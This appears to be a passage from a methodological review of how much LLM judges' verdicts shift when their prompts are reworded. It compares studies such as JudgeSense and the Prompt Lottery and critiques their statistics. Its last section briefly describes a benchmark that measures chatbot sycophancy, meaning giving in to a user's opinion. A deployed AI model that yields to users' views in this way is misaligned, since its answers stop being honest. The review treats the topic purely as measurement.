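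Noise can also distort a measurement in the other direction, making the judge look more sensitive to wording than it is. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) considers the case where a researcher estimates the judge's probabilities from a few calls per wording and then measures how far those estimates differ. Chance alone will make them differ, which adds a bias of (K − 1)U / (2KR), where K is the number of wordings, R the number of calls per wording and U the noise in a single call. With two wordings, the bias is a quarter of U for one call each and a fortieth of U for ten. Comparing separate calls removes the bias and needs only two calls per wording, the number JudgeSense makes. In one comparison, the correction reversed the ranking of a Qwen judge and a Gemma 3 judge by sensitivity to the prompt.

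### Results on the four tasks

Rewording reduced agreement on every task:

| Task | Judges above the 0.90 bar | Mean wording effect | Clearly beyond −0.02 after clustering by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | No, narrowly |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | No |

Since these judges have little noise, the effect of wording is roughly the share of verdicts that changed with the rewording, about 18 in 100 for coherence and 3 to 6 in 100 for the other tasks.

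Bellibatlu and colleagues test the averages against −0.02, the smallest effect they consider important in practice. A test against zero would mean little because the formula makes the expected effect negative whenever two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities. With enough data, almost any pair of wordings would show a statistically significant effect.

If the 25 judges are treated as independent, all four tasks clear the −0.02 threshold. But seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba and four are Llama models from Meta, and models in the same family can share a sensitivity that arose only once. Clustering by vendor treats each developer, rather than each model, as an independent observation. The averages stay the same but become less certain, and only coherence and factuality still clear the threshold. With a threshold of −0.05, only coherence would.

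The items are not fully independent either. For example, the 250 relevance items share 50 topics, and the 250 summaries describe 92 documents. Resampling whole topics and documents instead of single items made almost no difference, and the intervals stayed beyond −0.02 for all four tasks. The losses on relevance and preference are therefore well established for these 25 judges, but it is less clear that judges from other developers would show losses of the same size.

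JudgeSense is also better at estimating averages than at ranking judges. Of the 87 combinations above the bar, 36 had too few items to detect an effect as small as the one observed.

### How much of the coherence effect comes from the scale

Sixteen judges passed the 0.90 threshold on all four tasks, and 14 of them lost the most agreement on coherence. Coherence is the most subjective of the tasks, but it is also the only one with five possible answers. A small shift in a judge's assessment can move a rating from 4 to 3 but may leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged. Most of the changes in coherence ratings were of a single point.

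To see how much the rating scale contributes, Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to two groups, 4 or 5 and 3 or below. The mean effect for coherence shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. It was still the largest effect, but it was about 1.3 times that of factuality, down from about three times. The remaining gap of 0.017 is small, and the two averages cover different sets of judges. Dividing the scale at another point could also give a different result.

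The width of the scale matters just as much for the low figure on relevance. Either judges are steady when they choose between two passages, or a choice between A and B is too coarse to reveal their shifts. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so the result is not a reason to prefer two-label judges. But it does suggest that many changes in a five-point rating will not matter to a user who needs only a pass or a fail.

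The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the choice of task. On coherence, the most and least sensitive judges differed by 0.270, while the typical judge's results varied by 0.146 across the four tasks.

The wording effect does not measure the direction of a change, so it cannot separate random scatter from a consistent shift in strictness like the one in Zhang's results. JudgeSense also cannot show whether any of its wordings is stricter than the others. Each item appears under only one pair of wordings, so a difference between wordings could come from the items.

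### Larger models and an agent harness

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that size did not predict stability among three models from the same family, Qwen3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Three models are very few for this comparison. If size made no difference, stability would still rise with size across the three one time in six by chance, and a modest benefit from size could easily go undetected.

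The team also ran a judge inside an agent harness, which is software that surrounds a model with its own instructions and tools and may control the decoding settings. The wording effect was smaller there than when the team called the same judge directly, but the judge was less consistent. Its agreement between wordings fell, and its repeat agreement fell further. In an invented example, if agreement between wordings drops from 0.90 to 0.76 and repeat agreement drops from 0.98 to 0.80, the wording effect shrinks from −0.08 to −0.04 even though the verdicts are less reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge in the software where it will run and reporting repeat agreement alongside the wording effect.

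### When a wording changes the format of the reply

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a wording effect of −0.158 on relevance, nearly five times the average for that task. Its repeat agreement, 0.789, was the lowest in the study, so the 0.90 rule excludes this result.

A second reason for caution is that the parser could not read 32.7% of Claude's replies under one wording and 12.2% under the other. JudgeSense counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement, so much of the apparent effect may come from the format of the replies. Some of the relevance prompts tell the judge to answer "A or B only", and others leave out "only". Losing verdicts because of the wording is a real problem for anyone who runs the judge, but it does not show that Claude judged the passages differently.

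Refusals add to the uncertainty. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refused calls, about a quarter of Claude's total, out of the main calculation, but the wording can affect whether a judge refuses. Claude's agreement between wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on what the missing verdicts would have been.

### What was wrong with the withdrawn version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after review. Its 75 items were written directly into the program, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. The correct answer came first in every pairwise item, and one factuality prompt reversed the meaning of YES and NO, as described in the first section.

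The answer order undermined the results for preference and relevance. In the original experiment, A was the better answer to every preference item. Eight of the nine judges chose A every time, which gave them perfect consistency scores. The paper attributed this to position bias, but the data could not distinguish a judge that ignored the answers from one that judged every pair correctly. The new version shows each pair in both orders, and none of the 25 judges comes close to giving the same answer throughout.

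On factuality, eight of the nine judges at first appeared to change their verdict on about 37% of the items. Once the team corrected for the reversed prompt, those eight appeared perfectly consistent. The new items do not support that result either, since rewording them lowers consistency by 0.057 on average.

The old version reported that agreement between wordings on coherence was 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it advised readers which judges to use. It compared one verdict per wording, so a low score could have come from the judge's own noise, the wording or both. There is no longer usable data to support that advice.

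Another claim, that the format of the response matters more than the choice of judge, came from an analysis of just three judges, all from one vendor. With 25 judges, the team found that for coherence the choice of judge matters at least as much as the format. The team clusters by vendor because of this mistake.

The rebuilt benchmark went through faults of its own before release:

- The program rotated the prompts in step with correct and incorrect statements, so the choice of prompts gave away the answer.
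- Some responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels. A judge that reasoned consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.
- To stop judges from succeeding by picking the longer response, the team balanced the items by length. The way it did so left one group of items much harder than the other.

All three faults had passed the checks in place at the time. The team found them by asking how well a program with no understanding of the task could score. On the released items, always choosing A scores exactly 50% on both pairwise tasks, and choosing the longer text scores 48% on relevance and 51% on preference.

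### Limits of the current version

The most important assumption in JudgeSense is that both wordings in a pair require the same decision. An automatic check confirms that they require the same labels, that YES means the same thing in both, that each uses the vocabulary of its task, and that they are not near-duplicates. No independent readers have confirmed that the wordings mean the same thing. Weng and colleagues, by contrast, had three annotators approve every rewritten safety policy. Doing the same for JudgeSense would take little work, because five wordings per task make only ten pairs, or 40 across all tasks.

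The choice of judges also limits JudgeSense, which has no results for any OpenAI model. The team registered two of the company's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but dropped them because each task would have taken five to seven days on the provider's free allowance. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have needed 16 days. Few of the remaining judges are flagship models, although Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are. All the items are in English, and the main results apply to temperature zero.

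### OpenAI judges in other experiments

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% to 2.6% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, and 24.4% when the prompt changed. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 4.1% to 4.3% with the same prompt and 13.3% with a different one. Noise can therefore explain only a minority of the verdicts that changed with the prompt.

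Yorke ran GPT-4.1 under eight combinations of criteria, output format and task framing, repeating each one. In one combination, the share of questions whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns, and the overall score fell by 4.09 points. That prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, so it is not a paraphrase of the default. The result shows how much changing the instructions can affect the outcome, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording them.

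*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied noise in much more detail, with 50 repeated comparisons for each of 29 questions. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 1. Both answers to each question were good, which made the comparisons hard. On average, 13.6% of the trials went against the majority verdict for their question, but the rate varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in every trial on 11 questions, while on two others 46% of its trials went against the majority.

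Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. The true figure is higher, because the calculation compares each trial with the majority rather than with another trial. Based on the results for individual questions, two trials would disagree about 18% of the time for either judge, so repeat agreement is about 0.82, too low for the JudgeSense rule. Some of the disagreement may be position bias rather than random noise, because the order of the two answers varied between trials.

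Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of trials whose verdict differed from the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly on one question.

The wording test in the same study used ten questions and two prompts, with 20 trials per prompt for each judge. The majority verdict changed on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, or 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Yagubyan summarises this as a 25% change in outcomes between equivalent prompts, a figure that is easy to quote out of context.

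Even if the 20 cases were independent, five changes would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 47%, and the cases are not independent because both judges saw the same ten questions. Some majorities would also change without any rewording. On a question where 46% of trials go against the majority, two sets of 20 trials under the same prompt would produce different majorities more than 40% of the time. If the ten questions were about as noisy as the full set of 29, noise alone would change the majority in roughly one of the 20 cases. Noise probably does not explain all five changes, but the study did not check this by repeating the 20 trials under either prompt.

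The two prompts also differ in what they ask the judge to do. The first lists four criteria (overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness) and asks for exactly one label. The second asks which response better satisfies the user and tells the judge to "think step by step" before it answers. Reasoning first may itself change the verdict, so some of the five changes may be unrelated to phrasing.

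## Five wordings of the same judge, compared with human raters

JudgeSense measured the effect of replacing one close paraphrase with another. Subasic and colleagues at the freelancing company Upwork gave language-model judges five wordings of each prompt and tested whether people given the same instructions were more consistent. They call the problem a "prompt lottery" because a researcher who picks one wording cannot know which verdicts another would have produced.

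The study covers six kinds of judge and 12 datasets, which combine into 33 pairings:

| What the judge assesses | Scale | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (interesting, specific, understandable, overall quality) | Yes or no | 16 |
| Correctness of an answer | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Whether evidence supports an answer (groundedness) | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Overall quality of a reply, with prompts based on MT-Bench | 1 to 10 | 5 |
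| Match with a reference answer | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Summaries (coherence, consistency, fluency) | 1 to 5 | 3 |

Five models judged each of the 33 pairings under five wordings, for a total of 825 conditions. The models were GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B, all run at a temperature close to zero.

### Making and checking the paraphrases

In each set, one wording is the original prompt and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four. Human annotators reviewed them, and three language models then rated the similarity of each pair of wordings at 79% to 84% on average. Similarity in meaning, measured automatically with sBERT, averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical, while vocabulary overlap was only 0.38. Three annotators also rated whether each pair asks for the same task, averaging 76 out of 100.

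That average is reassuring, but Subasic and colleagues report no minimum score for keeping a pair. Weng and colleagues, by comparison, required unanimous approval from their annotators.

Some of the printed prompts would probably fail such a test. The original MT-Bench prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One of its supposed paraphrases lists accuracy and completeness, and another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A very clear answer with a factual error could deserve different scores under these two paraphrases. One of the five prompts for summary consistency includes a reference summary that the other four omit, so the evidence changes along with the instruction. One dialogue prompt changes "interesting" to "captivating and interesting", which arguably sets a higher bar.

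The correctness prompts are much more alike. All five require the key information from the reference answer, mention numbers and dates, rule out contradictions and allow extra detail.

### Baselines for judges and for people

Subasic and colleagues measured how much judges vary without rewording by running the same prompt five times on 100 items per model. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which extends kappa to more than two sets of verdicts), was 0.89. When they ran the same test at a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.39.

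For the human baseline, ten annotators rated 650 items using the reworded instructions. At least three people rated each item, and nobody rated the same item twice in a row under different instructions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, which the paper uses as the robustness level a judge should match.

The 0.80 is hard to interpret, partly because the paper describes its human figures as "normalized to 0–1" without giving the method. Kappa can range from −1 to 1, and the usual way to rescale such a range to 0–1 is to add 1 and divide by 2. If Subasic and colleagues did that, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. The figure also appears to measure agreement between different people, not one person's consistency across two wordings. People disagree for reasons unrelated to the instructions, so a single annotator may well be more consistent than the figure implies.

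The comparison also depends on the task. The prompts that the appendix labels as the user-study set ask how much of a reference answer's information a reply conveys. Judges reached a mean kappa of 0.39 on that kind of task, so the human raters' kappa is higher by 0.41, or by 0.21 if the human figure was rescaled.

Subasic and colleagues also cite earlier research in which paraphrased guidelines supposedly lowered human kappa from 0.81 to 0.72. Their source, *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German* (Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek, 2014), describes no such experiment. Its first group of annotators, who marked names in German sentences, reached an average kappa of 0.63. A second group reached 0.74 using guidelines with clearer rules and more examples. Because those guidelines were improved rather than just reworded, the gain is little evidence about the effect of paraphrasing.

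### How far rewording moves people

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) provides better evidence on human stability. It compares people with five open models on two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. For each task, the people and the models received the same ten versions of the instruction. Ten people rated each text under each version, and each person saw only one version per task.

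Eight of the 18 altered instructions shifted people's answers significantly, and most of those eight changed more than the phrasing. The largest shifts came from replacing the labels, for example with a seven-point scale. Others came from adding definitions or asking for a confidence score. Reversing the order of the labels also changed the offensiveness ratings. Neither changing "or" to "and" in the list of labels nor putting the labels in capitals had a significant effect on people's answers in either task.

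The answers to an altered instruction differed from those to the original by an average distance of 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Much of the human distance is probably sampling noise, because Li and colleagues had ten human answers per text and 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. The human distance also hardly varied from one instruction to the next (a standard deviation of 0.03, against 0.14 for models), as would be expected if it were mostly noise. The significance tests treat all responses as independent, although each person rated about 20 texts. Overall, the results suggest that surface changes affect people, but less than they affect these models.

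Survey researchers have long known that questions with the same meaning can draw different answers, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out. In that paper's test on a language model, using synonyms changed the labels by about 3 percentage points, which was not significant. Restructuring the clauses changed them by 8 to 28 points relative to the other phrasings.

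Agreement among human raters also depends heavily on how detailed their instructions are, so there is no single level of human agreement that every judge should match. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 posts as hateful or not. Kappa was 0.20 in the group that used its own judgement, 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines, and 0.15 in a control group without them.

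### Results by task and model

The table gives the Fleiss' kappa that Subasic and colleagues found between the five wordings:

| Task | GPT-4o | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3-VL | gpt-oss-120B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue quality | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Specific | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
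| Understandable | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Groundedness | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| MT-Bench | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Match with reference | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The averages for the five models are fairly close, from 0.33 to 0.47, but individual models vary widely from task to task. Rewording hardly changed Kimi K2.5's verdicts on groundedness (0.90), but its verdicts on whether a reply was understandable barely agreed across wordings (0.15). A judge that is stable on one task may therefore be unstable on another.

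Subasic and colleagues attribute the higher figures for correctness and groundedness to those tasks' more concrete criteria. That is plausible, but the prompts for those tasks are also closer paraphrases. The MT-Bench set had the second-lowest mean and the largest drop from its repeat baseline (0.70), but some of that drop reflects a changed task, because the list of criteria varies between wordings.

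### Where the headline figure of 0.24 comes from

The paper's main result is that rewording lowers kappa from 0.89 to 0.24, but the average in the table is 0.40. Weighting the rows by their number of pairings gives about 0.38, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain the gap.

The lower figure seems to pool verdicts from different models as well as different wordings. A caption in the paper describes the agreement as across both, and the pooled kappas in the text, 0.214 for yes-or-no tasks and 0.28 for the rest, average about 0.25. Two models can disagree about an item even under identical instructions, but the 0.89 baseline comes from repeated runs of one model. For wording alone, the fall is still large, from 0.89 to about 0.40.

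The paper bases its claim that newer models have the same problem on a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. Each model judged 400 examples under five wordings, and kappa between the two models was 0.82 on objective tasks, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries. Agreement between models doesn't show how much either model's verdicts depend on the wording. Two judges could agree under every wording and still both change their verdicts when the wording changes, or both could be stable and disagree because one is stricter. Testing the claim requires GPT-5.1's agreement with itself across the five wordings, which the paper doesn't report.

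JudgeSense, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, has more direct evidence on recent judges. The wording effect on coherence was −0.332 for the old Llama 3 8B, −0.180 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.072 for Kimi K3 and −0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On factuality, the three newer judges lost between 0.016 and 0.044. Newer judges can still be sensitive to wording, but some are much less so than Llama 3 8B.

### Kappa losses and agreement losses

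The average kappa loss in the Prompt Lottery study is 0.52, while the average losses in JudgeSense run from 0.034 to 0.181. The two scales are not the same. JudgeSense subtracts raw agreement rates, and kappa divides by the room left above chance. If chance agreement p_e stays constant, then

loss in kappa = loss in raw agreement / (1 − p_e)

When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 0.50, so a kappa loss of 0.52 means about 26 more verdicts in 100 disagree. If 90% of the verdicts are "yes", chance agreement is 0.82, and the same loss means only about 9 more in 100. JudgeSense's average losses correspond to between 3 and 18 verdicts in 100, so the two studies' results are closer than they first appear.

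The change of scale doesn't remove the difference entirely. For the MT-Bench prompts, which have ten possible scores, chance agreement might be around 0.25, so a kappa loss of 0.70 would mean that more than half of the scores change. No average in JudgeSense is that large. Its paraphrases are short and close, whereas the Prompt Lottery prompts also vary the judge's role, the layout and the description of the scale.

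### Similar prompts and similar accuracy

If judges responded only to meaning, one might expect prompts with more similar meanings to produce more similar verdicts. Subasic and colleagues found a non-significant correlation of −0.11 between sBERT similarity and kappa, and concluded that judges respond to surface features. But the similarity scores lay between about 0.92 and 0.95, and a range that narrow would hide most relationships. The measure may also be too coarse, since prompts with different lists of criteria score as nearly identical.

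They also looked for features that make a wording dependable, including the judge's role, the form of the instruction, the layout of the criteria and the strictness of the output format. They measured dependability by how well different models agreed under each prompt. Stricter formats appeared to raise kappa by 0.076 per step, but the effect shrank to 0.031 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the other features. No other feature had a clear effect.

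Rewording made almost no difference to how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores. On three datasets with public human ratings, the default wording had correlations of 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, and the best wording had 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49. The paper emphasises that the default ranked third or fourth out of five, but with differences this small the order is mostly chance. The best wording was also picked after the fact from a set that included the default, so it could not have scored lower.

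We can infer little about stability from correlations this modest, because two wordings that each correlate at 0.45 with human scores could correlate with each other at anything from −0.6 to 1.

### Rankings of target models

In a separate test, one judge ranked four target models under all five wordings, using 100 items per task and averaging over three samples:

| Task | Mean Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
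| MT-Bench prompts, DailyDialog | 1.00 |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench prompts, persona-based dialogue | 0.80 |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 |

On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. On DailyDialog the order never changed. (The paper also gives a reversal rate of 40% for SummEval, which doesn't fit a tau of 0.64. With four models, that tau implies about 18% reversed pairs.)

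The correctness ranking was far less stable than the MT-Bench ranking, even though correctness had a higher mean kappa (0.47, compared with 0.28 for the MT-Bench prompts).

The most likely explanation is that the target models' scores are closer together on SQuAD than in dialogue. SQuAD questions are easy for strong models, so their scores may be almost tied. If one model gets 94 answers in 100 right and another gets 93, two changed verdicts can put the second ahead. In dialogue, suppose one model averages 8.5 out of 10 and another 7. If a stricter wording lowers every score by a point, kappa drops sharply but the ranking stays the same. Subasic and colleagues don't report the scores behind the rankings, so this explanation is untested.

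It would also explain why the MT-Bench prompts all produced the same ranking on DailyDialog, even though they name different criteria and had one of the lowest kappas. If a team only wants to know which chatbot is better, and its chatbots differ widely in quality, rewording may be harmless even when it changes most of the individual scores.

The ranking test also has no baseline from repeating the same wording. If the models really are nearly tied on SQuAD, a repeat might reorder some of them too.

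### Combining verdicts across wordings

One remedy is to judge each item under all five wordings and combine the scores. Subasic and colleagues compare four ways of doing this: taking the most common score, taking the average, keeping only items on which more than half of the wordings agree, and using the agreed score where there is one and the average elsewhere. The table shows the correlation with human scores, next to that of the default wording:

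| Dataset | Default wording | Most common | Average | Over 50% agreement only | Agreed score, else average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The paper recommends keeping only the items with over 50% agreement among the wordings, a method that gives the highest correlation with human ratings on all three datasets. But this drops the other items, which make up 41% of the total across all the tasks with graded scores. People and judges probably agree less on those items under any method, so removing them would raise the correlation even if the remaining scores were no better.

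The last column includes the contested items again. This lowers the correlation from 0.62 to 0.51 on Topical-Chat and from 0.55 to 0.52 on LLM-Arena, both worse than a plain average. On Upheld it falls only to 0.61, which would be a real advantage over the average, but the confidence interval printed for that figure (0.48 to 0.62) is identical to the one for the average and may be a copying error.

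Averaging keeps every item and still raises the correlation above the default wording's by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, more than half of the total gain on each dataset. The rest of the gain appears when contested items are removed, so a fair test would compare it with the default wording's correlation on the same reduced set. Dropping items may be acceptable when cleaning training data, but it is a poor choice for a benchmark, where the hard cases may be the ones that separate the target models.

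The gain from averaging depends on how closely the wordings track one another. If five equally good wordings each correlate at r with human scores and at ρ with one another, their average correlates with human scores at

r / √((1 + 4ρ) / 5)

On LLM-Arena, the rise from 0.49 to 0.54 implies a ρ of about 0.78. On Upheld, the rise from roughly 0.43 for a typical wording implies a ρ of about 0.54. The wordings therefore rank items broadly similarly, even though they often assign different scores.

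It is also unclear whether the different wordings produce the improvement, because averaging five noisy scores usually helps, wherever the noise comes from. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the obvious control, which is to send one wording five times at a higher temperature and average the scores. In their baseline, repeats of a single wording at a temperature of 0.7 had a kappa of 0.39, almost the same as the 0.40 between different wordings at a temperature near zero. This suggests that repetition could supply about as much variety and might work well. However, they found that combining wordings gives more consistent results than combining different models, which a later section covers.

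### Deciding when one call is enough

Using five wordings takes five times as many judge calls as using one, so Subasic and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the items that need all five. From the item and the judge prompt, it predicts whether the first verdict will match the consensus of all five. If it predicts a match, the system keeps the first verdict. Otherwise, the system runs the other four wordings. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained on 369,625 examples.

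The case for extra calls is weaker than the paper suggests. On graded tasks, the default wording matched the consensus in 44% of cases, which the paper describes as disagreement in more than half. But 41% of cases had no consensus. If the 44% is a share of all cases, as seems likely, the default wording contradicted a consensus in only about 15% of them.

On yes-or-no tasks, the default wording matched the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, and the paper advises against extra calls there. For comparison, any one of five coin flips would match the majority of the five 69% of the time. The mean kappa on these tasks was only 0.34. High agreement and a low kappa can both occur if most verdicts are "yes". The 94.7% is a poor guide for a team that uses the judge to find the few items that deserve a "no".

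The paper estimates that the classifier cuts the cost from five calls to about two. The first step is the cost of reaching a consensus without it. On graded tasks, 38% of items reach one after three calls, and the other 62% use all five:

0.3768 × 3 + 0.6232 × 5 = 4.25 calls

The classifier recognises 69.42% of stable items, meaning those where one call is enough. The paper then calculates

0.6942 × 1 + 0.3058 × 4.25 = 1.99 calls

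This treats 69.42% as the share of all items that need only one call, when it is the share of stable items. Only 44% of graded items are stable. The classifier also wrongly passes 14.94% of the unstable ones, so the share that stops after one call is

0.44 × 0.6942 + 0.56 × 0.1494 = 0.39

The expected number of calls is therefore 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 4.25, or about 3.0. It would be nearer 3.4 if most items that go past the first call need all five. The reduction from five calls is between 30% and 40%, not the paper's 60%. The paper's figure would be correct if every item were stable, but the other four wordings would then be unnecessary.

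About a fifth of the items that stop after one call would be unstable ones that the classifier missed. Subasic and colleagues regard such misses as worse than unnecessary calls, yet they chose DeBERTa over RoBERTa, another small language model that seems to miss far fewer. The scores in their preliminary comparison imply that RoBERTa caught about 98% of unstable items and DeBERTa about 82%, while the two were almost equal at recognising stable ones. However, the appendix defines the two labels the other way round from the main text. If the appendix is right, the comparison reverses, and the cost formula uses the wrong error rate.

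## Studies that found judges stable under rewording

Some researchers argue that language models are far less sensitive to wording than most studies suggest. Several papers that use judges as a tool also report that changing the judge prompt had little effect.

### Rigid answer matching

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument. It tested seven target models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the answer options (letters or numbers) and the requested reply format.

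The team scored the answers both with conventional software and with a judge. On multiple-choice questions, the software compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options and ignored any written reply. On questions about stories, it counted the words that the model's answer shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks if the reference answer was "50 years". The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

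Most of the variation between templates disappeared when the judge did the scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the software scored it, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, but twelve results with that standard deviation can span at most about 2.5. Older models showed the same pattern; for Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8.

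The ranking of the target models also became more consistent. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates:

| Benchmark | Software | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
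| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the software scored only the four open models, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns. The last column is probably higher because the three commercial models nearly always rank above the open ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models still depended a good deal on the template.

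On MATH, the software could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. This supports the explanation that rigid matching made its rankings less stable elsewhere.

Three students also checked 3,600 of the answers by hand. The judge agreed closely with their majority verdict (kappa 0.92), so it handled answers in many formats well. But the students' labels show that the target models' answers did change with the template. Across all twelve templates, the answers were either all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions overall and on only 52% of those from GPQA. The averages were steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

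### What a fixed judge prompt leaves untested

Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions to the target models, not to the judge. The judge prompt differed slightly between benchmarks, but the team never compared two judge prompts on the same answers, so their results cannot show whether rewording the prompt changes a judge's verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that if a judge removes a benchmark's prompt sensitivity, researchers still need to measure how much sensitivity the judge itself adds.

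The study does show that a judge can handle variation in the item. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports similar evidence from a harder task, in which a judge must find the step where an AI system's work went wrong. Rewriting the reasoning at that step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points (95% interval −2.2 to 4.9) and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4 points (−2.7 to 3.5). Neither change was distinguishable from zero, although the intervals include effects of a few points.

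Verdicts are also likely to be stable when a judge only has to match a short answer to a reference. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for six of the seven target models and by 0.8 for the other. In *PoTRE* (2026), judges from three developers agreed on 97% to 98% of 100 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Both tests changed the judge model but not the prompt. The Prompt Lottery study did reword the prompt, and its mean kappa for matching a reference answer was only 0.39. However, its judges rated the degree of the match from 1 to 5, which leaves much more room for disagreement than a yes or no.

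The argument about rigid matching also applies to studies of judges. In JudgeSense, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent sensitivity to wording on the relevance task may come largely from failures to parse its replies.

### A new output format in a persuasion study

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) changed the judge prompt in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, which tests whether chatbots give in to a user's opinion. A simulated user talks to a chatbot for five turns about a contested topic, either asking for its opinion or arguing for one side. A judge, Qwen3.5-397B, then labels the chatbot's final reply as agreeing with a claim, disagreeing with it, staying neutral or refusing.

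Nogueira and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt changed the verdicts of their judge, Qwen3.5-397B. The original prompt asked for the verdict between two tags, while the new one asked for a structured record with the evidence and reasoning before the verdict. The judge gave the same label both times to 275 (92.0%) of the 299 conversations with a valid verdict under both prompts. With the original prompt, it agreed with three other judge models on 77.7%, 86.7% and 90.0% of conversations. The researchers conclude that changing the prompt matters less than changing the judge.

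The difference is clear for Grok 4.2, the judge that agreed least, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 90.0% falls within the 95% interval around 92.0% (about 88% to 95%). A different prompt change could also have produced a different figure. This one altered the output format and the order of the reasoning but kept the four verdict categories, so it did not test other ways of describing them.

The team did not send either prompt twice, so some or all of the 24 changed labels may be due to the judge's own noise rather than the new format.

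Neutral verdicts changed more often than the others. At least 11 of the 24 changed verdicts had been neutral under the original prompt. Qwen3.5-397B labeled only about 10% to 13% of conversations neutral, or 30 to 39 of them, so roughly a third of its neutral verdicts changed, compared with about 5% of its other verdicts. These results therefore give much less reason to trust a count of neutral chatbots than a verdict on which side a chatbot took.

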